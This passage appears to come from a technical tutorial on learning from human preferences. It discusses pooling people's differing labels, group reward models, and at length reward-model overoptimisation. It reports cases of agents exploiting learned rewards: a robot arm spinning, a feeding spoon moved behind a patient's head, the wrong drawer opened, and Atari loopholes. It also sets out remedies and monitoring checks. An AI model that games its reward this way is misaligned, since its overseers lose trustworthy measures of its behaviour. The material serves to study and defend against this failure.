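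Shani and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty. The error bound is proportional to the number of turns and inversely proportional to the number of updates. With 10 turns and a penalty of 0.1, the bound guarantees a KL divergence of 0.01 only after at least 3.2 million updates, and the number can be much higher if the reference policy makes some actions very unlikely.

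They tested MTPO on a simulated teacher that had to adapt to a student's preferred way of learning. Gemini Ultra, a large language model, judged pairs of conversations. It chose conversations from a version of MTPO with a blended opponent over those from multi-turn training with a reward model in 71% of comparisons for a 770-million-parameter agent, and in 86% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Both methods outperformed training on judgements of single turns.

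These results are not evidence that the judge's preferences were cyclic, because MTPO can outperform the reward-model method even when a reward function explains every preference. In another test, an agent had to sell a car for as much as possible, and preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. MTPO earned an average reward of 58.6, compared with 53.2 for the reward-model method. Shani and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalise better because its predictions depend less on which policy produced the training data.

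Playing the game did not always help. When trained on judgements of single turns, Nash-MD lost to the reward-model method in 63% of comparisons. Shani and colleagues think the judgements were inaccurate and that training on them moved Nash-MD further from the reference policy. The agents in these tests were all small by current standards, and no people took part as users or judges.

### Pooling people with unseen differences

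Combining people's labels can cause problems even without a cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, which is anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who gave the label. They prove that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another option, if every pair is equally likely to be compared.

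Suppose 60% of residents rank the routes A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other routes. But everyone prefers B to C, so B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins only 60%. The fitted returns are about 1.2 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C, and the robot takes B. If residents had compared only A and B, the robot would have taken A.

The minimax winner is A, but A is not necessarily the better choice. Choosing A means the robot would give 40% of residents their last choice on every delivery, while B is nobody's last choice. Randomising protects a minority only if the preferences form a cycle.

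The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the residents who want A claim that C is better than B, B's share of wins falls to 40% and the robot takes A.

Neither method accounts for how strongly people feel. Suppose the robot could save time by stopping on a ramp. For 80% of residents this has a value of 1, but for the 20% who need the ramp it has a value of −20, so the average is −3.2. If 80% of labels favour stopping there, both a reward model and the minimax winner would follow the majority. The labels would be the same if the value to the minority were only −0.1. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, however many there are.

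Their own method can at least detect hidden context. It predicts a range of possible returns for each option and calculates how much of the variation the visible features explain. On language-model data that combined labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, this share was 0.53, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 for each type of label alone. A low share does not prove that people want different things, because random errors also count as hidden context. Repeated labels can help distinguish random errors from real disagreement.

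### Separate rewards for different groups

If each label is stored with the name of the person who gave it, the developer can fit a separate reward model to each person. Each of the three residents has a consistent ranking, so this removes the cycle. But one person may not provide enough labels to train a good model, and the developer has to test each person's policy. That testing can be a serious burden for medical devices. In the United States, for example, powered medical exoskeletons for the legs require software validation and clinical evaluation.

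Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose training one policy for each group of similar users. Their method, PREC, first learns to summarise movements from everyone's recordings without using any labels. It then repeats two steps:

1. It assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains that user's "good" and "bad" labels.
2. It retrains each group's reward model mainly on its members' labels, giving everyone else's a small weight so that a group with few members does not overfit.

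Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated locomotion tasks with 30 scripted users, who each labelled 50 or 100 clips. The users placed different weights on qualities such as stability and energy efficiency. Separate policies for three or five groups of users satisfied them better than one shared policy, both on average and among the least satisfied 30%. These group policies also did better than 30 individual policies, because each user's reward model had too few labels. The pattern largely held when the researchers changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

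The tests did not include real people or physical robots, and real users may not fall into such clear groups. The designer must also choose the number of groups. Still, when a robot serves one person at a time, as an exoskeleton does, a few well-tested policies seem better than a random compromise between incompatible preferences.

Separate policies do not help when the same behaviour affects everyone. A delivery robot, for example, can take only one route at a time, and it affects all the residents along that route.

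### Randomised compromises in physical tasks

Taking each route a third of the time may be fair if the robot makes hundreds of deliveries and the differences are minor, because everyone often gets their first choice. For a single decision with serious consequences, a lottery only determines who loses. A route that would endanger someone is unacceptable even a third of the time, so designers should exclude such options before looking for a compromise, whatever the majority prefers.

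A physical agent must also pick one complete plan and stick to it, because switching between plans at every step could make it hesitate or hit something. Even when each plan is safe, people nearby may find the robot harder to predict, and developers have to test every behaviour in the mixture.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) argues that the game is too pessimistic because it prepares the policy for the worst possible opponent. The paper instead proposes repeatedly replacing the current option with a randomly chosen one, favouring options that people prefer to the current one. For the three residents, this method also ends up choosing routes at random, taking each a third of the time.

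They also prove that both approaches stay close to the reward-based solution when a reward function explains nearly all the preferences and a penalty keeps the policies near a reference policy. The size of the majorities in any cycle is therefore worth measuring before replacing a reward model. If each majority is only 51 to 49, any of the routes is almost as good a compromise as the lottery, and a designer can choose the most predictable one.

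When the majorities are larger, a timetable can replace the lottery. Assigning each route to particular days would have the robot use the routes equally often over time, and residents would know when to expect it.

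## Detecting a policy that exploits the learned reward

Even if people agree with one another and label every clip correctly, a reward model fitted to their answers is less reliable on behaviour unlike the clips they compared. Training moves the policy towards behaviour with the highest predicted return, which can include unfamiliar behaviour whose reward the model overestimates. When it does, the predicted return rises and levels off, which looks like convergence, while the agent gets worse at the task.

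As the learned reward rises, the policy's true performance improves for a while and then often declines. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls this overoptimisation. Other researchers call it reward hacking, or treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once someone uses it as a target.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

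The reward model doesn't have to be biased for this to happen. Suppose it correctly predicts that the delivery robot's route A is worth 3. The robot could also take many unfamiliar routes, all worth 1. The model's predictions for these are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the robot takes the route with the highest prediction, the average results are:

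| Unfamiliar routes considered | Chance of choosing one of them | Predicted return of the chosen route | True return of the chosen route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3.01 | 2.95 |
| 10 | 21% | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 90% | 3.52 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 4.24 | 1.00 |

As the robot considers more routes, the one it chooses has a higher learned reward but a lower true reward. More labels for route A would not help, because the model already scores that route correctly.

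An error that is the same for every route does no harm in this example, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the effect of an error depends on how it relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours. True performance can therefore also rise throughout training or fall from the start.

A consistent error in the learned reward can make the true return rise and then fall. Suppose the true reward counts parcels delivered, but the learned reward gives equal credit for parcels and photographs of doorsteps, which appeared in many of the preferred clips. A parcel uses two units of battery and a photograph uses one, and the battery holds 99 units. While there is battery to spare, training increases both equally, up to 33 of each. After that, the robot can raise the learned return only by giving up one parcel for every two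 extra photographs, and it ends up taking 99 photographs and delivering nothing. Over training, the learned return climbs steadily from 0 to 99, while the true return rises from 0 to 33 and falls back to 0.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric version of this explanation. Early in training, the policy can move in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest. Once it reaches a limit of what is possible in the environment, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. They trained agents in small artificial environments on rewards that differed from the true one by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return peaked and then fell. They created the incorrect rewards by mixing random reward functions, so this figure is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs with human feedback.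 The effect was milder in agents that gave less weight to future rewards.

### Training on a frozen reward model

Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model only to comparisons of early, unskilled Pong play, and the agents they trained with it kept up endless rallies. This result doesn't show whether a reward model trained on a full set of labels would be safe to reuse.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested this on nine Atari games. They first trained agents on expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, collecting labels throughout training. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

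The new agent, trained on the finished reward model, did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished model should have made the games easier to learn. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the plots for these three games, the predicted reward rises sharply while the game score collapses. There is only one run per game, but the gap is far too large to be ordinary variation in the score.

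The original agents had trained successfully with the same reward models while those models were still being updated. When one of these agents found a loophole, clips of it soon came up for comparison, and the new labels lowered the reward for that behaviour. The new agents probably explored in a different order and found loopholes that the original agents never reached. A reward model that has produced one good policy may therefore be unsafe for training another.

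Some loopholes came from slightly mistimed reward. The learned reward usually matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and Ibarz and colleagues say that agents could exploit the mismatch over short intervals. Other loopholes came from what people chose to reward. In Pong and Breakout, the human labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by letting the ball pass and getting an easy hit after the restart.

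### Accurate reward models that produce bad policies

Developers often check a reward model by testing how well it predicts comparisons that they kept out of its training data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show that a model can pass this test and still be a poor objective. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons from a scripted teacher, then trained one policy on each learned reward and another on the true reward:

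| Simulated task | Reward model's test accuracy | Learned return, policy trained on learned reward | Learned return, policy trained on true reward | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% | 97% |

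The policies trained on the learned reward scored higher on it than the good policies did, so the optimisation had worked. The reward models had learned features that correlated with good behaviour in the labelled clips but did not make it good, which Tien and colleagues call causal confusion. In the reaching task, faster arm movements were slightly more common in high-reward states, so the agent folded its arm and spun it as fast as it could. The test clips came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour as the training clips, and presumably contained little or no spinning of this kind.

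Removing irrelevant features such as joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input greatly improved the reaching agent but did not help in the feeding task, where the model needed the misleading feature. Most of the labelled clips showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face, so the model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The robot could then earn more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

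Missing information was even more harmful. When the model could not observe what happened to the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%.

### What recent robot experiments add

Freezing a reward model was an unusual test in 2018 but is now common practice. Developers train general-purpose reward models that score videos of robots, then use them to train many policies. Robots also search for high-scoring actions while they work, so a policy that behaved well in training can start exploiting the reward model after deployment.

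Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the effect of this search. Their planner starts with a policy that copies recorded behaviour. At each step it generates 256 variations on that policy's next 20 actions, scores them with the reward model and carries out the first action of a weighted average. A plan's weight is proportional to exp(score/λ), so a smaller λ concentrates the weight on the highest scores and makes the search harder. These are the true returns:

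| Task and labels | Copied policy, no planning | Gentle search (λ = 3) | Hard search (λ = 0.01) | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, 2,000 crowd-sourced labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 scripted labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 scripted labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

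Hard search worked well with the true reward, so the drop in performance came from the reward models. The model trained on human labels had the highest test accuracy, at 97%, yet with hard search the robot never opened the drawer in 20 attempts. The labeller could not choose between the clips in 55 of the 300 pairs, and the accuracy test covered only pairs with a clear answer. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, the robot opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. The planner chooses between similar plans, so it depends on the close comparisons that people find hardest.

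Harder search did help on a window-opening task at every label budget, so exploitation is not inevitable. Performance can also fall for reasons other than a flawed reward model. On a hopping task, harder search gave worse results even with the true reward, because the robot often toppled after the 20 steps planned.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that a rising success rate can hide. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model, as the reward. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it failed the task and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. With the simulator's own record of success as the reward, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

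The resulting policies behaved similarly on a physical robot. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 8% of 120 trials before this training, 24% after training on Robometer, and 10% after training on the simulator's record.

This can happen even when Robometer scores the wrong drawer below the right one. On the initial policy's attempts, its average scores were 0.64 for success, 0.61 for opening the wrong drawer and about 0.18 for other failures. In theory, training with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy multiplies the frequency of each outcome by a factor roughly proportional to exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, a calculation using only these average scores predicts that successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, both replacing attempts in which the robot did little.

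This gives developers a check they can run before training. They run the initial policy a few hundred times, sort the outcomes, and see whether any kind of failure scores above the average of the outcomes it could replace. Luo and colleagues ran the check in nine studies, and it was right in all of them. In seven, they made the prediction before training. The check can only catch failures that the initial policy already produces, so it would probably have missed the spinning arm.

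### Fresh labels on current behaviour

Of the four main remedies, only new comparisons can correct the reward model itself. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on clips from the planner's own attempts to open the drawer. With hard search, the true return rose from 504 to 834. This remedy helped more than any other they tested.

People have to keep labelling for as long as the policy keeps changing, and each round can help less than the one before. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which studied chatbots that give a single reply, found that repeated rounds of labelling reduced overoptimisation, but the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, although it limited how far the policy could improve.

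Over 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues added comparisons of the latest policy's behaviour, but the policy remained poor even though the reward model's test error stayed very low. New labels can mark a behaviour as bad, but the reward model still has to learn which feature makes it bad. In the scratching task, for instance, larger networks and more data did not help, but performance improved dramatically when the researchers gave the model an input indicating whether the robot had scratched the itch.

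### Pessimistic ensembles

An ensemble can make the agent cautious about unfamiliar behaviour. Suppose five reward models predict returns of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 for an unfamiliar route. The average is 4, which is higher than route A's return of 3. Subtracting the standard deviation of about 2.3 leaves 1.7, so the robot stays on route A. This method takes more computation, and the robot can reject an unfamiliar route that is actually better.

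Subtracting the standard deviation of the models' predictions fails if all the models make the same mistake. In Bakshi and Bose's tests, this correction raised the return with hard search from 504 to 801 on the drawer task with scripted labels. With human labels, the return was only 261 even with the correction, and on the plate task it was slightly lower than without it. The real spread of errors was up to 2.8 times as large as the disagreement between the models, which had all learned from the same labels.

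*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies pessimism more broadly, training the policy against every reward function that is sufficiently correlated with the true one instead of a handful of fitted models. The developer must estimate how strong that correlation is.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A penalty for moving away from a trusted policy keeps the agent where the reward model is more reliable. Most chatbot training penalises changes in the probabilities of the model's actions. For an agent that acts over many steps, small changes in these probabilities can add up. If a robot's trusted policy makes a wrong turn at 0.1% of steps and its new policy does so at 1%, the KL divergence is only about 0.014 per step. But over 200 steps, the chance of at least one wrong turn rises from 18% to 87%, and the robot can then spend the rest of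 the run in streets that the trusted policy rarely visits.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore limit changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. They also replace KL divergence with χ² divergence, which penalises rare situations much more heavily. If the new policy visits a state 100 times as often as the trusted one, the KL penalty there depends on log 100, or about 4.6, while the χ² penalty depends on 100 itself. They tested both kinds of limit on hand-written rewards with known flaws. These are the median true returns, in thousands for traffic and glucose:

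| Policy | Traffic control | Pandemic response | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained with no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL limit on action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² limit on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Either limit prevented disaster, but only the limit on visits clearly improved on the trusted policy in all three tasks. The table shows the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer without access to the true reward could not have identified so easily. The pandemic results also show that staying close to a mediocre policy can mean missing a far better one. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between the two limits to matter for language-model agents that hold long conversations or use tools, but they did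 not test any.

Their program estimates how far the agent has moved by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and it updates that network throughout training. Tien and colleagues tried a similar penalty with a network that they trained once in advance, but the results got worse because the agent learned to exploit the fixed network, just as it can exploit a fixed reward.

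Bakshi and Bose limit the planner's search according to how well the reward model ranks the planner's own options. They estimate this from 100 pairs of plans, and the planner does not search if the ranking is no better than chance. With this limit, the robot opened the drawer and moved the plate in every run. But its returns were only 86% to 94% of what the copied policy achieved without planning, so the rule mainly limited the harm from planning on these tasks.

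### Stopping early

If the true return peaks during training, the developer can try to stop at the peak. Karwowski and colleagues treat the learned and true rewards as two directions and assume a limit θ on the angle between them. Their rule stops training when the learned reward's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. In the battery example, the angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 71% of the steepest possible gain. The gain drops to 32% when the battery runs out, and training stops with 33 parcels delivered.

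The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also gives no protection if the true angle is larger than θ, and nobody knows that angle when the reward comes from human judgements.

Stopping early would have reduced wrong-drawer failures but not eliminated them, because they increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved further from its starting point. Luo and colleagues instead changed the reward. After each simulated attempt, their program returned every object the instruction had not mentioned to its original place, rendered the images again and scored the new images. Wrong-drawer failures then rose by 1.9 points, and success by 14.1. The method needs a simulator and an instruction that names the right object.

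### How to judge a run

None of these remedies is reliable enough for a developer to trust the learned return alone. The most direct test for exploitation is a blind comparison between the latest policy and an earlier one. The developer runs both from the same starting situations and shows videos of each pair of complete runs, in random order, to people who did not label the training data. If the learned return has risen but these judges prefer the earlier policy, the agent is probably exploiting the reward model. With 100 pairs, anything from about 40 to 60 wins for the new policy is consistent with no difference. The judges will miss anything the videos do not show, and they may share the original labellers' misconceptions. They can also miss rare failures, since a problem that occurs in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs.

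The developer should also plot the learned return against a measure that played no part in training, such as the number of parcels that arrive undamaged. With positive circuits, for example, the learned return would rise while deliveries stopped. All the points should come from the same version of the reward model, because programs often rescale the reward when they refit the model. The plot cannot reveal harm that the independent measure omits. A count of successful attempts would have looked fine in the drawer experiment, so it helps to count each kind of failure separately.

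Accuracy on recent behaviour shows whether the reward model still works for what the agent now does. People compare about 100 pairs of new clips, some from the latest policy alone and some pairing it with older policies, and the developer checks the model's predictions before adding these labels to the training data. Some loss of accuracy is normal, because clips from one policy tend to look alike. Labelling some pairs twice shows how much of the disagreement is noise. The labellers should also be new. Bakshi and Bose used human comparisons to set the planner's limit, and the robot opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs when the comparisons came from the person who had trained the reward model, but in 10 of 10 when they came from someone else. Both people called about 70% of the pairs ties, and leaving ties out makes the model look more accurate than it is.

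Measuring disagreement within an ensemble of reward models takes no human time, so a program can monitor it continuously. A sudden increase suggests that the agent has started behaving in unfamiliar ways and that people should label some of the new behaviour. Low disagreement is weak evidence of safety, because models trained on the same labels can all be wrong in the same way.

Finally, the developer should repeat the training with several random seeds, which change the network's starting weights and the agent's early exploration. If the agent finds a loophole in one run out of five, three runs have a 49% chance of revealing it and ten have an 89% chance. Repeated runs can't reveal a flaw that affects all of them equally. Training at least one new agent from scratch on the final reward model, as Ibarz and colleagues did, is also worthwhile, especially if other agents will use that model.

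The blind comparison and the plot are most informative together:

| Learned return | Independent measure | Judges prefer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | The new policy | The agent is improving |
| Rising | Falling | The old policy | The agent is exploiting the reward model |
| Rising | Rising | The old policy | The agent has developed a fault that the measure leaves out |
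| Flat | Flat | Neither | Training has settled or stalled |

If the judges prefer the old policy, the developer should go back to it, have people compare clips of the new behaviour with clips of the old, and refit the reward model before training continues. If the same fault returns after several rounds of labelling, the reward model's inputs may lack the information needed to detect the fault, and the developer should change them.
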